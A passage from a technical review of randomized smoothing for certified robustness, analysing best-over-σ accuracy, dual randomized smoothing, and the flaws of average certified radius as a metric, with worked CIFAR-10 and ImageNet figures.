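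| 0.75 | 48.2 | 44.6 | 34.3 | 48.2 | 76.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 38.5 | 31.0 | 38.5 | 62.3 |
| 1.5 | 0.0 | 27.1 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 62.3 |
| 1.75 | 0.0 | 20.6 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 43.2 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.3 | 19.3 | 43.2 |
| 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.2 | 14.2 | 43.2 |

The fifth column combines results from different networks, so reading it as one classifier's certified accuracy curve overstates what any of the three can do. The network that classifies 76.3 per cent of the images correctly certifies none at r = 1.0, and the network that certifies 19.3 per cent at r = 2.0 classifies only 43.2 per cent correctly.

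Each network falls furthest below the best-over-σ column at a different radius. The largest shortfall is 38.5 points for σ = 0.25 (at r = 1.0), 19.3 points for σ = 0.5 (at r = 2.0), and 33.1 points for σ = 1.0 (at r = 0). Anyone who uses just one of these networks therefore has to accept a shortfall of at least 19 points at some radius between r = 0 and r = 2.5.

### Whether the practice is justified

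Sun and colleagues recommend best-over-σ accuracy as one replacement for ACR when the sample budget and failure probability are fixed. They have in mind a setting where one chooses a radius of interest and then develops the best model for it. Deterministic certified training, which proves robustness without random sampling, already works this way. When Cohen and colleagues compare smoothing with a deterministic method, they plot a separate curve for each perturbation size that the method takes as a training setting, much as they plot one for each σ.

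The practice also makes comparisons between training methods fairer, because different methods do best at different noise levels. At σ = 0.5 and r = 1.5 on CIFAR-10, CAT-RS leads Gaussian training by 17.7 points. But Gaussian training does better at that radius with σ = 1.0, where its certified accuracy rises to 13.1 per cent, above the constant-classifier line. When each method uses its best noise level, CAT-RS's lead shrinks to 14.0 points.

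Best-over-σ accuracy also removes most of the zeros caused by the radius cap, because the row can stay above zero up to the cap of the largest σ tried.

The objection is that a deployed system has one σ and its owner does not know how large a perturbation an attacker will use. A best-over-σ row shows how much a training method could certify at radius r if r were the only radius that mattered. That is a reasonable way to assess a training method, but somebody deciding whether to rely on a particular classifier needs the whole curve at the σ in use.

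Choosing σ requires a view about which radii matter. Choosing the σ with the largest area under its certified accuracy curve is the same as choosing by average certified radius (ACR), because the two quantities are equal. For CAT-RS, the areas are 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815 for σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, so this rule selects σ = 1.0, the network with the lowest ordinary accuracy. If attacks are instead equally likely to have any size from 0 to 1, averaging each curve over that range gives about 56 per cent for σ = 0.25, 51 per cent for σ = 0.5 and 37 per cent for σ = 1.0, which reverses the order. The area rule gives a percentage point of accuracy at r = 3 as much weight as one at r = 0.1, and few applications call for that.

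### Selecting on the images that give the score

Sun and colleagues note that Carlini and colleagues (2023) and Xiao and colleagues, in their paper on DensePure, already report the best accuracy across σ. Both methods build the base classifier from a diffusion model, an image generator that can remove noise, followed by a classifier. Sun and colleagues say these papers avoided the weaknesses of ACR unintentionally.

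If the same images are used both to pick the best network and to score it, its score will be too high on average, because it won partly by luck on those images. Cohen and colleagues' opening table has this problem, since it repeats the best accuracy at each radius from an appendix table based on 500 test images. The inflation is probably small, because the winning σ leads by 3 points at r = 0.5 and by 4 points at r = 1.0, and only σ = 1.00 can certify anything at the two larger radii.

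The inflation grows with the number of candidates that are about equally good. Suppose several networks have the same true accuracy at some radius, and any two disagree on 64 of 500 test images. The difference between two measured accuracies then has a standard error of 1.6 points. On average, the best of three networks scores about 1.0 point above the true accuracy, and the best of twenty about 2.1 points above it. With 10,000 test images and the same rate of disagreement, these figures fall to 0.2 and 0.5 points.

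Three noise levels that differ by factors of two are rarely equally good at the same radius, so the choice of σ contributes little error of this kind. Other hyperparameters (settings the researcher chooses before training) are a bigger concern, because many of their values produce similar networks. If a method is tried with twenty settings and only its best result on 500 ImageNet images is reported, it could appear two percentage points better than an equally good method tried with one setting.

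Selecting hyperparameters separately for each radius has a further effect that more test images would not remove, because different settings suit different radii. The training method that Sun and colleagues propose makes three changes to Gaussian training, and they report all eight combinations of those changes at three noise levels, 24 networks in all. With all three changes, the best accuracy at r = 0 across the noise levels is 76.6 per cent. Choosing the best combination for each radius as well raises this to 81.3 per cent, which is the figure for Gaussian training with none of the changes. From r = 0.5 onwards, the extra choice adds at most 0.1 points. A table made this way would make the method appear to improve certified accuracy at large radii without losing any ordinary accuracy, but its r = 0 figure would come from a network trained without the method.

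Researchers can remove the inflation due to luck by choosing σ and the other settings on images outside the test set. They should use the same sample budget for this as for the final results. With only 1,000 copies per image, they would reject σ = 0.25 for CAT-RS at r = 0.75 purely because of the lower cap on the certified radius, and the certified accuracy in the final table would be 3.6 points lower. Using separate images does not address the effect of specialised settings, so the table also has to show which settings produced each entry or use one configuration throughout.

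### Choosing the noise level for each input

Sun and colleagues also urge researchers to treat σ as a variable rather than a fixed hyperparameter. If a system could choose a suitable σ for each image, its owner would not have to choose a single σ for all of them.

The certificates for individual noise levels do not cover a system that runs the smoothed classifier at several levels and returns the answer with the largest certified radius. Suppose the answer at σ = 0.25 is "cat" with a radius of 0.6, and the answer at σ = 1.0 is "dog" with a radius of 0.3, so the system returns "cat". Moving the input by a distance of 0.2 can change each radius by up to 0.2, so the radius for "cat" may drop to 0.4 while the radius for "dog" rises to 0.5. The system then switches to the answer from σ = 1.0 and returns "dog", even though both certificates were valid and neither smoothed classifier changed its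 answer.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2026) reviews earlier attempts to deal with this problem before proposing a new one. All three researchers also worked on the critique of ACR. Wang and colleagues (2021) divide the input space into balls, each with its own constant σ, and Alfarra and colleagues (2022) use a similar strategy. The system has to create and store these balls while it is in use, so it cannot process images in parallel, and its result for one image depends on the images that came before. A certified accuracy computed this way could change with the order of the test images.

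Súkeník and colleagues (2022) avoid the memory and let σ vary with the input, but they find that a proof based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma permits only very slight variation. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so Gaussian noise vectors with σ = 0.5 have a typical length of 27.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.35. Increasing σ by 5 per cent raises the typical length to 29.1. A worst-case base classifier could use length alone to return one class on about 97 per cent of the noisy copies at the lower noise level and about 3 per cent at the higher. The proof must cover such a classifier, so it can guarantee almost nothing when σ differs this much between neighbouring inputs.

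Jeong and Shin's (2024) multiscale smoothing uses a few fixed noise levels in sequence. It chooses the largest σ at which it can certify the input, running further rounds of certification if necessary. Sun, Mao and Vechev object that this σ is often not the best one. For example, an image with p_A = 0.6 at σ = 1.0 has a certified radius of 0.25, but if its p_A is 0.95 at σ = 0.5, the radius there is 0.82. When they computed the best σ for each CIFAR-10 test image with a fixed base classifier, it varied widely between 0.125 and 1.0.

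### Dual Randomized Smoothing

Sun, Mao and Vechev's solution is to require σ to be constant near each input and to leave it free elsewhere. Let σ(x) be the noise level that the system chooses at x. Suppose that σ(x) does not change within a distance Rσ of the input x₀, and that the classifier smoothed with the fixed noise level σ(x₀) has a certified radius of Rc at x₀. Their theorem states that the complete system gives the same answer at every point closer to x₀ than

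min(Rσ, Rc).

At any point within both Rσ and Rc of x₀, the system uses the noise level σ(x₀), because the point is within Rσ. It therefore gives the answer of the classifier smoothed with that fixed level, which is the same as at x₀ because the point is also within Rc. The values of σ(x) further away do not affect this result.

The system still has to prove that σ(x) is constant near the input. Choosing one of a few noise levels is itself a classification problem, so Sun, Mao and Vechev apply randomized smoothing to it as well. The system handles an image in two stages:

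1. It adds noise at a fixed level σₑ to many copies of the image. A network called the variance estimator votes on which noise level suits the image (0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 in the main CIFAR-10 experiments). CERTIFY returns the winning level and the radius Rσ within which that vote stays the same.
2. It adds noise at the winning level to fresh copies and runs CERTIFY on the classifier, which returns the class and the radius Rc.

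The certified radius of the image is the smaller of the two. Since Rσ has its own cap, proportional to σₑ, Sun, Mao and Vechev set σₑ at least as high as the largest available noise level. The estimator must therefore select σ = 0.25 for an image that suits it using copies with σ = 1.0 noise.

Either certificate may be wrong, so the two failure probabilities add up. Allowing 0.0005 for each keeps the total at 0.001. Sun, Mao and Vechev calculate that, at σ = 1.0 with 99 per cent agreement among 100,000 copies, this lowers Rc only from 2.2900 to 2.2877. Taking the smaller of the two radii lowers the result much more, because an image with a large Rc gets a small certified radius if the estimator's vote is close.

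To train the estimator, they certify each training image at every candidate noise level, using only 100 noisy copies to save time. The training target gives each level a weight proportional to the exponential of its radius, instead of marking only the level with the largest radius. Choosing a level whose radius is close to the largest therefore counts as a smaller error than choosing one that would leave the image without a certificate. They also penalise votes that change between noisy copies, because inconsistent votes lower Rσ.

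Certifying an image takes 22.58 seconds on average at N = 10,000, about 60 per cent longer than the 14.07 seconds for ordinary smoothing. Multiscale smoothing takes 20.21 seconds. These times exclude training. Preparing the estimator's training data took 6 hours on one graphics processor for CIFAR-10 and 42.2 hours on 128 graphics processors for ImageNet (about 5,400 processor-hours).

Sun, Mao and Vechev's headline results on CIFAR-10 are relative improvements over multiscale smoothing of 15.6, 20.0 and 15.7 per cent at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. In absolute terms, the gains are 6.1 points (45.27 against 39.15 per cent), 5.7 points (34.15 against 28.46) and 3.4 points (24.68 against 21.33). At r = 0, their dual system is 6.0 points behind multiscale smoothing.

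Their table also includes Carlini and colleagues' classifier at single noise levels. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent, with N = 10,000 throughout.

| System | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single σ = 0.25 | 86.61 | 57.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Single σ = 0.5 | 73.49 | 49.46 | 28.58 | 11.22 | 0.00 |
| Single σ = 1.0 | 47.98 | 32.17 | 19.34 | 10.30 | 4.89 |
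| Dual, same classifier | 68.34 | 41.28 | 19.85 | 7.62 | 3.54 |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned denoiser | 76.51 | 39.15 | 21.33 | 11.40 | 5.31 |
| Dual, fine-tuned classifier | 70.53 | 45.27 | 24.68 | 12.46 | 6.65 |

With the same classifier, the dual system falls below the best single σ at all eleven radii in the full table. A perfect choice of noise level for each image, with no limit from Rσ, could never do worse than the best single σ and would usually do better. The shortfall, 15.7 points at r = 0.5, therefore comes from poor choices of σ and votes that are not stable enough.

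The CIFAR-10 table supports only a weak form of Sun, Mao and Vechev's conclusion that their method performs well at both small and large radii in a way that no single noise level can match. Even after fine-tuning (further training of the classifier at the noise levels the estimator selects), the dual system scores 1.7 to 4.8 points below the unmodified σ = 0.5 classifier at every listed radius up to 1.25, and 1.2 points above it at r = 1.5. From r = 1.75 onwards, the σ = 0.5 classifier scores zero because those radii are beyond its cap, but the dual system certifies at most 8.83 per cent, less than the 10 per cent of a constant classifier.

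The case for the dual system is stronger on ImageNet. After fine-tuning, it certifies 74.0, 60.6, 48.0 and 33.6 per cent at radii 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The unmodified σ = 0.5 classifier is ahead at all four radii, but by no more than 4.4 points, and at r = 2.0 it certifies nothing while the dual system certifies 17.0 per cent. A constant classifier would certify only 0.1 per cent, so this is a real gain in range for a modest loss at smaller radii. Multiscale smoothing certifies more than the dual system at r = 0 (75.0 per cent) and r = 2.0 (25.2 per cent), but the dual system leads by 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 points at the three radii in between.

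The theorem also allows a different network at each noise level, with the estimator choosing one for each image. Best-over-σ accuracy describes a collection of networks with no way to choose among them. The estimator provides a way, but it requires the second certificate. Sun, Mao and Vechev tried this with one network for σ = 0.25 and another for σ = 1.0, and found that better networks produced a better combined system.

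Someone must still decide which noise levels the estimator can choose from, and this decision has much the same effect as choosing a single σ. In tests with the unmodified classifier on CIFAR-10, offering only 0.25 and 0.5 gave a certified accuracy of 78.37 per cent at r = 0 and 25.90 per cent at r = 1.0, but nothing was certified from r = 1.75 onwards. Adding 1.0 to the set extended the range to r = 2.5, where certified accuracy was 1.83 per cent, but lowered accuracy at r = 1.0 to 19.85 per cent. Adding 0.75 as a fourth option lowered accuracy at every radius reported.

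## Averaging the radii: what the average certified radius rewards

Readers of certified accuracy curves have to decide which radii matter. The average certified radius (ACR) replaces that decision with the mean of the radii, counting wrong and abstained inputs as zero. However, the same improvement in the base classifier raises the ACR by very different amounts depending on the input, and a classifier that ignores its input can score well.

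### ACR as the area under the curve

Zhai and colleagues note in passing that ACR equals the area under the certified accuracy curve. The proof takes two lines. Let R_i be the radius that counts for test input i. Since R_i is never negative,

R_i = ∫₀^∞ 1[R_i ≥ r] dr,

because the integrand is 1 up to R_i and 0 beyond it. Averaging over the m test inputs and exchanging the sum with the integral gives

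ACR = (1/m) Σ R_i = ∫₀^∞ (1/m) Σ 1[R_i ≥ r] dr = ∫₀^∞ (certified accuracy at r) dr.

Inputs with a radius of zero pass the test R_i ≥ r at r = 0 even when the prediction is wrong, but this doesn't change the area under the curve because it affects only a single point. For the five invented inputs used earlier, the curve is at 60 per cent up to r = 0.414, at 40 per cent up to 1.145 and at 20 per cent up to 1.906. The area is 0.248 + 0.292 + 0.152 = 0.692, which equals the average radius of 0.693 apart from rounding.

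The identity also provides a rough check on published tables. Sun and colleagues report certified accuracies for CAT-RS on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.729 up to r = 1.75. The reported ACR is 0.757, so the other 0.028 must come from radii between 1.75 and the cap at 1.906, which requires an average certified accuracy of 18 per cent over that range. That agrees well with the reported 20.6 per cent at r = 1.75.

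The average certified radius counts every unit of radius equally, whichever input it belongs to. Raising one image's radius from 0 to 0.5 increases the average as much as raising another's from 1.4 to 1.9, although the first image had no guarantee before and the second already had a large one. A network can lose its guarantees on two images with radii of 0.45 and keep the same average if the radius of a third rises from 0.9 to 1.8.

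ACR divided by the radius cap is the expected certified accuracy against an attack whose size is uniformly distributed between zero and the cap. At σ = 0.5, this is 40 per cent for CAT-RS and 29 per cent for Gaussian training. A different assumption about attack sizes can reverse the order. If they follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.25, so that small attacks are the most common, the same two curves give about 56.6 per cent for CAT-RS and 57.5 per cent for Gaussian training. Neither assumption is unreasonable, but ACR has only the uniform one built in.

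### What a gain in p_A is worth

A training method changes radii by changing p_A, so it helps to know how much radius a small gain in p_A buys. Write z = Φ⁻¹(p_A), so that Φ(z) = p_A. Differentiating both sides with respect to p_A gives φ(z) · dz/dp_A = 1, where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. Since the radius is σz,

dR/dp_A = σ / φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)).

The density is highest at z = 0 and falls off very fast, so the slope is smallest at p_A = 0.5 and grows without limit as p_A approaches 1.

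| p_A | Radius | Slope (radius per unit of p_A) | Multiple of the slope at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5σ | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 5.7σ | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 37.5σ | 15 |
| 0.999 | 3.09σ | 297σ | 118 |
| 0.9999 | 3.72σ | 2,526σ | 1,008 |

Raising the share of an input's noisy copies that the base classifier gets right from 0.9998 to 0.9999 adds 0.18σ to the certified radius. An input that starts at 0.5 has to reach 0.57 for the same gain. An input that goes from 0.30 to 0.49 gains nothing, even though the base classifier gets nearly two thirds more of its noisy copies right.

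Sun and colleagues claim that an improvement on easy inputs can contribute "more than 1000x" as much to ACR as one on hard inputs. The table supports this only for p_A above about 0.9999, where the multiple passes 1,000. This range is narrow, because with 100,000 noisy copies no lower bound on p_A can exceed 0.99993. Sampling increases the contrast in this range. If all but one of the copies agree, the radius is 3.74σ, and if all of them agree, it is 3.81σ. The last copy adds 0.072σ, about 2,900 times what one more agreeing copy adds to an input with only just over half of its votes.

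They also write, mistakenly, that the slope is close to zero as p_A approaches 0.5. The radius is close to zero there, but the slope is 2.5σ just above 0.5 and zero below it. They are about right that raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. With 100,000 copies, the first step adds 0.71σ, taking the radius from 2.29σ to 3.00σ, and a p_A of about 0.76 gives a radius of 0.71σ.

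At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS has a p_A of at least 0.977 on 38.5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images, and these images contribute about 84 per cent of its ACR. Another 11.8 per cent of the images have a p_A between 0.5 and 0.841 and contribute about 4 per cent. The 37.7 per cent that CAT-RS gets wrong or cannot certify contribute nothing.

When Zhai and colleagues put the radius into MACER's training objective, they found that maximising it directly made the gradients explode, because Φ⁻¹ is so steep near 0 and 1. They therefore stopped rewarding an input once Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) reached a set limit, which was 8 in their main experiments. If all the other votes go to one class, this limit corresponds to a radius of 4σ, just beyond the cap of 3.81σ. The limit keeps the gradients finite, but training still rewards larger radii across the whole range that ACR can register.

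Sun and colleagues caution that a larger reward for raising p_A on easy inputs does not make p_A easier to raise there. This caveat matters because the factor of 1,000 depends on measuring progress in units of p_A. Suppose instead that training halves the share of noisy copies the base classifier gets wrong. Going from 40 to 20 per cent wrong adds 0.59σ to the radius, while going from 1 to 0.5 per cent adds 0.25σ and going from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent adds 0.20σ. On this scale, the reward is larger for less certain inputs. Which scale better reflects the effort of training is an empirical question, and Sun and colleagues treat it as one, hypothesizing that concentrating on easy inputs raises ACR and then training networks to test this.

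A defender of ACR could also reply that nobody wants a high p_A for its own sake. The certificate protects a distance, and a unit of distance near the cap protects as much space as one near zero. That is a fair reply, but it leaves open whether a unit of distance is worth the same on every input. The objection about inputs with p_A below 0.5 holds on any scale. Such an input adds nothing to ACR until its p_A passes 0.5, so a method judged by ACR gains nothing by improving inputs that it cannot bring past that threshold.

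### The constant classifier

In their critique, Sun and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that for every target M and every failure probability α, there is a sample budget N that gives the constant classifier an ACR above M with confidence at least 1 − α.

The proof uses only the radius cap. Take a dataset with K classes. The most common class accounts for at least 1/K of the inputs, since otherwise the classes could not add up to the whole. Let the classifier always return that class. On every input of the class the prediction is right and all noisy copies agree, so the radius is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)). All other inputs count as zero. Therefore

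ACR ≥ (σ/K) · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and the right-hand side grows without limit, which proves the theorem. The proof does not need the confidence clause, because the true p_A is 1 and so every lower bound below 1 is correct.

To find the N that reaches a given M, require Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)) > MK/σ. Applying Φ and taking logarithms gives (log α)/N > log Φ(MK/σ). Both logarithms are negative, so dividing by the second one reverses the inequality:

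N > log α / log Φ(MK/σ).

The formula printed in the proof has this fraction upside down. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0 and a target of 0.844, the highest ACR in Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table, the printed formula gives N = 2. With two copies and α = 0.001, the lower bound on p_A is 0.03 and CERTIFY abstains on every image. The corrected formula gives about 4 × 10¹⁷ copies per image. The error doesn't affect the theorem, which only requires that some N exists.

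If σ stays fixed, the theorem matters little in practice, because the corrected number of copies, 4 × 10¹⁷, would take about two million years to process for one image at the speed of the original 2019 experiments. The cap grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of N, as these values for α = 0.001 show.

| Sample budget N | Radius cap | ACR of the constant classifier on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
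| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.381σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 0.435σ |
| 10,000,000 | 4.83σ | 0.483σ |
| 1,000,000,000 | 5.68σ | 0.568σ |

Ten thousand times as much computation raises the score by half. Doubling it would take about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ copies per image.

A much easier way to raise the constant classifier's ACR, which the theorem does not cover, is to increase σ. Its ACR is also proportional to σ, and raising σ does not reduce its accuracy because it ignores its input. On CIFAR-10 at the usual N = 100,000, its ACR is 0.381σ, so any σ above 2.21 gives a score above 0.844. At σ = 2.25, the constant classifier has an ACR of 0.858 and an accuracy of 10 per cent. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the noise's standard deviation is more than twice a pixel's full range. Each correctly classified image gets a radius of 8.6, although some CIFAR-10 images of different classes are only 3.61 apart.

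At the noise levels that papers use, the constant classifier scores below every method in the CIFAR-10 table. Its ACR is 0.095, 0.191 and 0.381 at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, against 0.486, 0.562 and 0.534 for Gaussian training, the weakest method at each level. On ImageNet, with a thousand balanced classes, it would need a σ of about 280 to beat the best published score in Sun and colleagues' table. The result matters when a comparison mixes noise levels, because the ACR of most methods in the CIFAR-10 table rises with σ and a reader could assume that the largest value belongs to the best classifier. It also matters when the data are unbalanced. In the invented screening set, where 85 per cent of the images show healthy tissue, a constant classifier gets 85 per cent of the largest ACR that any classifier could have, at every σ and every N.

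The constant classifier is easy to recognise from its certified accuracy curve, which is a flat line, but not from its ACR of 0.858, because a useful classifier with smaller radii on more images could have the same ACR.

### Rankings that change with the sample budget

Larger sampling budgets raise all radii, but not by the same proportion. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a balanced two-class dataset, σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One classifier always predicts the same class, so it is right on half of the inputs, and its predictions under noise are unanimous on every input. The other has a p_A of 0.9 for the correct class on every input. Recomputing the example reproduces their figures.

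| Sample budget N | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, p_A = 0.9 everywhere | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 | constant |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 | p_A = 0.9 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 | constant |

The order flips twice because the second classifier's score rises quickly at first, as sampling error shrinks, then levels off at Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. The early rise takes it past the constant classifier. The constant classifier's score is half the cap, which grows without limit as N increases, so it eventually moves ahead again and stays there. At the usual N = 100,000, the constant classifier scores 1.91 and the second classifier about 1.27. ACR therefore ranks a classifier that is wrong on half of the inputs far above one that is right on all of them with a certified radius of more than 1.2.

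The second column of scores assumes that exactly 90 per cent of the copies agree on every input. In a real run the count varies, which raises the average radius a little, because one more agreeing copy adds more to the radius than one fewer subtracts. With random counts, the second classifier scores about 0.560 at N = 50 and 0.915 at N = 200. The constant classifier still scores higher at N = 50, but the second flip comes slightly above 200 copies, which does not change the lesson of the example.

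Two invented classifiers do not show that the ranking of real networks depends on N, and one line of theory suggests that it should not. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, wanted to certify models that answer questions about images, for which 100,000 runs per input are out of reach. They derived how much of the ideal ACR, the one that an infinite budget would give, remains with n copies:

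ACR with n copies / ideal ACR ≈ 1 − 1.64 · z_α/√n.

The loss in certified accuracy, averaged over all thresholds on p_A between 0.5 and 1, is at most about z_α/√n, where z_α is Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2), or 3.29 at α = 0.001.

| Copies n | Share of ideal ACR that remains | Limit on the average loss of certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46% | 33 points |
| 1,000 | 83% | 10 points |
| 10,000 | 95% | 3.3 points |
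| 100,000 | 98% | 1.0 point |

Both results assume that nearly all inputs have a p_A of at least 0.7 and that none has a p_A of exactly 1. They replace the Clopper–Pearson bound with a normal approximation, which is poor for small n and p_A near 1, and they use the two-sided value 3.29 where a one-sided bound needs 3.09. The second result also averages over thresholds spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, which puts half of the weight on radii below 0.67σ and little on the large radii that a small budget cannot certify at all.

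Seferis and colleagues tested the first formula on LLaVA 1.6, an open model that takes an image and a text prompt. They paired an image with prompts asking for harmful content, added noise to the image with σ = 0.5, and had a second language model judge whether each reply was harmful. With 100 copies, the average radius was about 60 per cent of its value with 1,000 copies and about half its value with 10,000. The formula predicts 55 and 49 per cent. Certified accuracy with 80 to 100 copies was about 15 per cent lower than with 10,000, a loss well within the limit.

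The formula shrinks every radius by the same factor only because of an approximation in the proof. If the factor were the same for every input, changing the budget could never change a ranking. The exact loss depends on p_A through a function that Seferis and colleagues treat as constant, at 12.14, for p_A between 0.7 and 1. Evaluating their expression gives about 19 at p_A = 0.7, 10 at 0.9 and 21 at 0.999, so inputs at either end of the range lose about twice as large a share of their radius as those in the middle. For the five invented inputs, where unanimous votes dominate, going from 100,000 copies to 10,000 cuts the ACR by 10 per cent, whereas the formula predicts 4 per cent.

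Real networks can be checked without running them, because their published curves contain the p_A distribution. We can interpolate between the accuracies in Sun and colleagues' table for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, and compute the average radius that 100 copies would give at each p_A with α = 0.001. The results are approximate.

| Training method | ACR at N = 100,000 | Estimated ACR at N = 100 | Share that remains |
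|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 0.562 | 0.289 | 51% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 0.347 | 46% |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 0.760 | 0.343 | 45% |

The formula's prediction of 47 per cent is a good estimate of the overall loss, but small departures from it are enough to reverse the top two methods. Sun and colleagues' method leads CAT-RS by 0.003 with 100,000 copies but trails it by about 0.004 with 100, because it has more near-unanimous inputs, which lose the most when the cap is lowered. Wider gaps can close too. SmoothMix, which calibrates the confidence of the smoothed classifier, leads the method that penalises inconsistent predictions by 0.022 at N = 100,000, but by the same calculation the two are level at N = 100.

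Gaussian training stays far behind in both columns, so its rank is secure. The order of neighbouring methods could change, however, and papers base claims of progress on gaps of one or two hundredths. An ACR is therefore incomplete without its N and α, and two ACRs with different budgets are not comparable even at the same σ.

### Dividing by the noise level

Since σ can inflate ACR, an obvious fix is to divide ACR by σ. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports ACR/σ for models that fill gaps in a knowledge graph, a store of facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". These models represent each entity by a vector, and Song and colleagues add the noise to the vectors. They divide by σ because the vectors have no natural scale. One model's values may be ten times as large as another's, and the noise has to be larger in proportion.

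Dividing by σ makes sense in that setting, because multiplying all the vectors and σ by ten would multiply ACR by ten without changing any prediction, while ACR/σ would stay the same. ACR/σ still depends on the budget, though. With 1,000 copies and a confidence of 99.9 per cent, as Song and colleagues use, no model can score above 2.46. Their best model scores 0.578 and certifies 26.6 per cent of the test facts, so the average radius among the certified facts is 2.17σ, not far below that ceiling. Without their denoising step, the same model scores 0.572 and certifies 26.3 per cent, and the average radius among its certified facts is also 2.17σ. The gain in ACR/σ therefore comes entirely from certifying slightly more facts.

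Dividing ACR by σ removes too much for images, because pixel values have a fixed range and a radius of 1.0 means the same at every σ. Dividing the best CIFAR-10 scores of Sun and colleagues by the noise level gives 2.26 at σ = 0.25, 1.52 at σ = 0.5 and 0.84 at σ = 1.0. Plain ACR ranks the three in the opposite order. ACR/σ stops the constant classifier from gaining by more noise, since its score on CIFAR-10 is 0.381 at every σ, but it rewards very low noise instead. With almost no noise, nearly every noisy copy of an image gets the same label as the original, so the score approaches 3.81 times the ordinary accuracy. A network with 95 per cent accuracy and σ = 0.001 could score about 3.6, close to the maximum, while none of its radii exceeded 0.0038. That is less than the smallest possible change to one colour value, which is 1/255, or about 0.0039.

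Dividing ACR by σ doesn't change any ranking at a single σ, and the steep reward for near-unanimous inputs remains. The division only changes the units, which is useful when the inputs have no common scale but misleading when they do.

### Taking the median

A median resists extreme values, so it might give the easiest inputs less weight than ACR does. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) reports median radii for language models that classify network traffic as normal or as one of several kinds of attack. The models read features such as port numbers and packet counts as text, and Li adds noise only to the features that an attacker can set. Each noisy copy requires running a model with eight billion parameters, so Li uses only N = 200, with α = 0.001.

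For one of the models, Qwen3-8B, on the HIKARI-2021 dataset, the median radii are 0.456, 0.913 and 1.826 at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The radius cap for N = 200 and α = 0.001 is 1.826σ, or 0.456, 0.913 and 1.826. All three medians sit exactly at the cap. They show that all 200 copies agreed on at least half of the inputs in the calculation, and nothing about how robust those inputs are beyond that. The median doubles when σ doubles because the cap does. (Li puts the cap at σ = 0.25 at about 0.453, slightly below the reported median, which is impossible. The formula gives 0.456.)

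When the median radius equals the cap, it is determined by the number of copies drawn. If Li had drawn 1,000 copies and all of them had agreed on those inputs, the first median would have been 0.616 instead of 0.456, with the same model and noise. Li reran the certification at σ = 0.25 with 1,000 copies, but compared only abstentions and certified accuracy at r = 0.05, a radius far below the cap. At that radius, the larger budget raised certified accuracy by only 1.2 points on average across six combinations of model and dataset, and by at most 4.1 points.

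LLaMA3-8B on another dataset, CIC-IDS-2018, has medians of 0.456, 0.762 and 0.958. Only the first is at the cap, so the other two describe the model. We still can't interpret the increase from the first to the second, because the first would probably have been larger with more copies.

Li's medians also leave out the inputs on which the procedure abstained. On a third dataset, RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3-8B with the default training abstains on 78 per cent of the inputs at σ = 0.25, so its median of 0.045 covers only the remaining 22 per cent. A classifier that abstained on nearly every input and was unanimous on the few others would have a median at the cap. Counting wrong and abstained inputs as zero, as ACR does, fixes this. The median is then the radius at which the certified accuracy curve crosses 50 per cent.

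With this definition, we can read the median off published curves. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, interpolation gives about 0.41 for Gaussian training and 0.52 for CAT-RS. The constant classifier has a median of zero on CIFAR-10 for any σ and N, because it is wrong on 90 per cent of the images. Increasing the radii of near-unanimous inputs doesn't change the median if those radii are already above it.

The median, however, depends on only one point of the curve. At σ = 1.0, six of the seven methods in Sun and colleagues' table classify fewer than half of the images correctly, so their medians are all zero. Only Gaussian training has a positive median, about 0.05. CAT-RS has a median of zero even though it certifies 22.0 per cent of the images at r = 1.75 and 14.2 per cent at r = 2.5, against 9.2 and 2.3 per cent for Gaussian training.

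## Comparing training methods by average certified radius: what the experiments show

Averaging the radii rewards extra agreement on inputs whose noisy copies already agree, and counts inputs with a p_A below one half as zero. Sun and colleagues argue that competition on ACR has therefore favoured training methods that neglect hard inputs to enlarge the radii of easy ones. They support this with a survey of published claims and measurements on trained networks. They also built a training method that deliberately neglects hard inputs, and found that it matches or beats the best ACR on CIFAR-10.

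### Six ways to train the base classifier

Most of the comparisons involve the same six methods.

- Gaussian training minimises the ordinary classification loss (cross-entropy) on noisy copies of each training image.
- SmoothAdv (Salman and colleagues, 2019) searches for a small change to the image that lowers the average probability of the correct class over several noisy copies. It then trains on noisy copies of the changed image.
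- MACER (2020) adds a term that rewards a larger certified radius, using averaged class probabilities in place of votes so that the term has a gradient.
- Consistency, which Jeong and Shin (2020) proposed in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, penalises predictions that differ between noisy copies of the same image. A factor λ sets the strength of the penalty.
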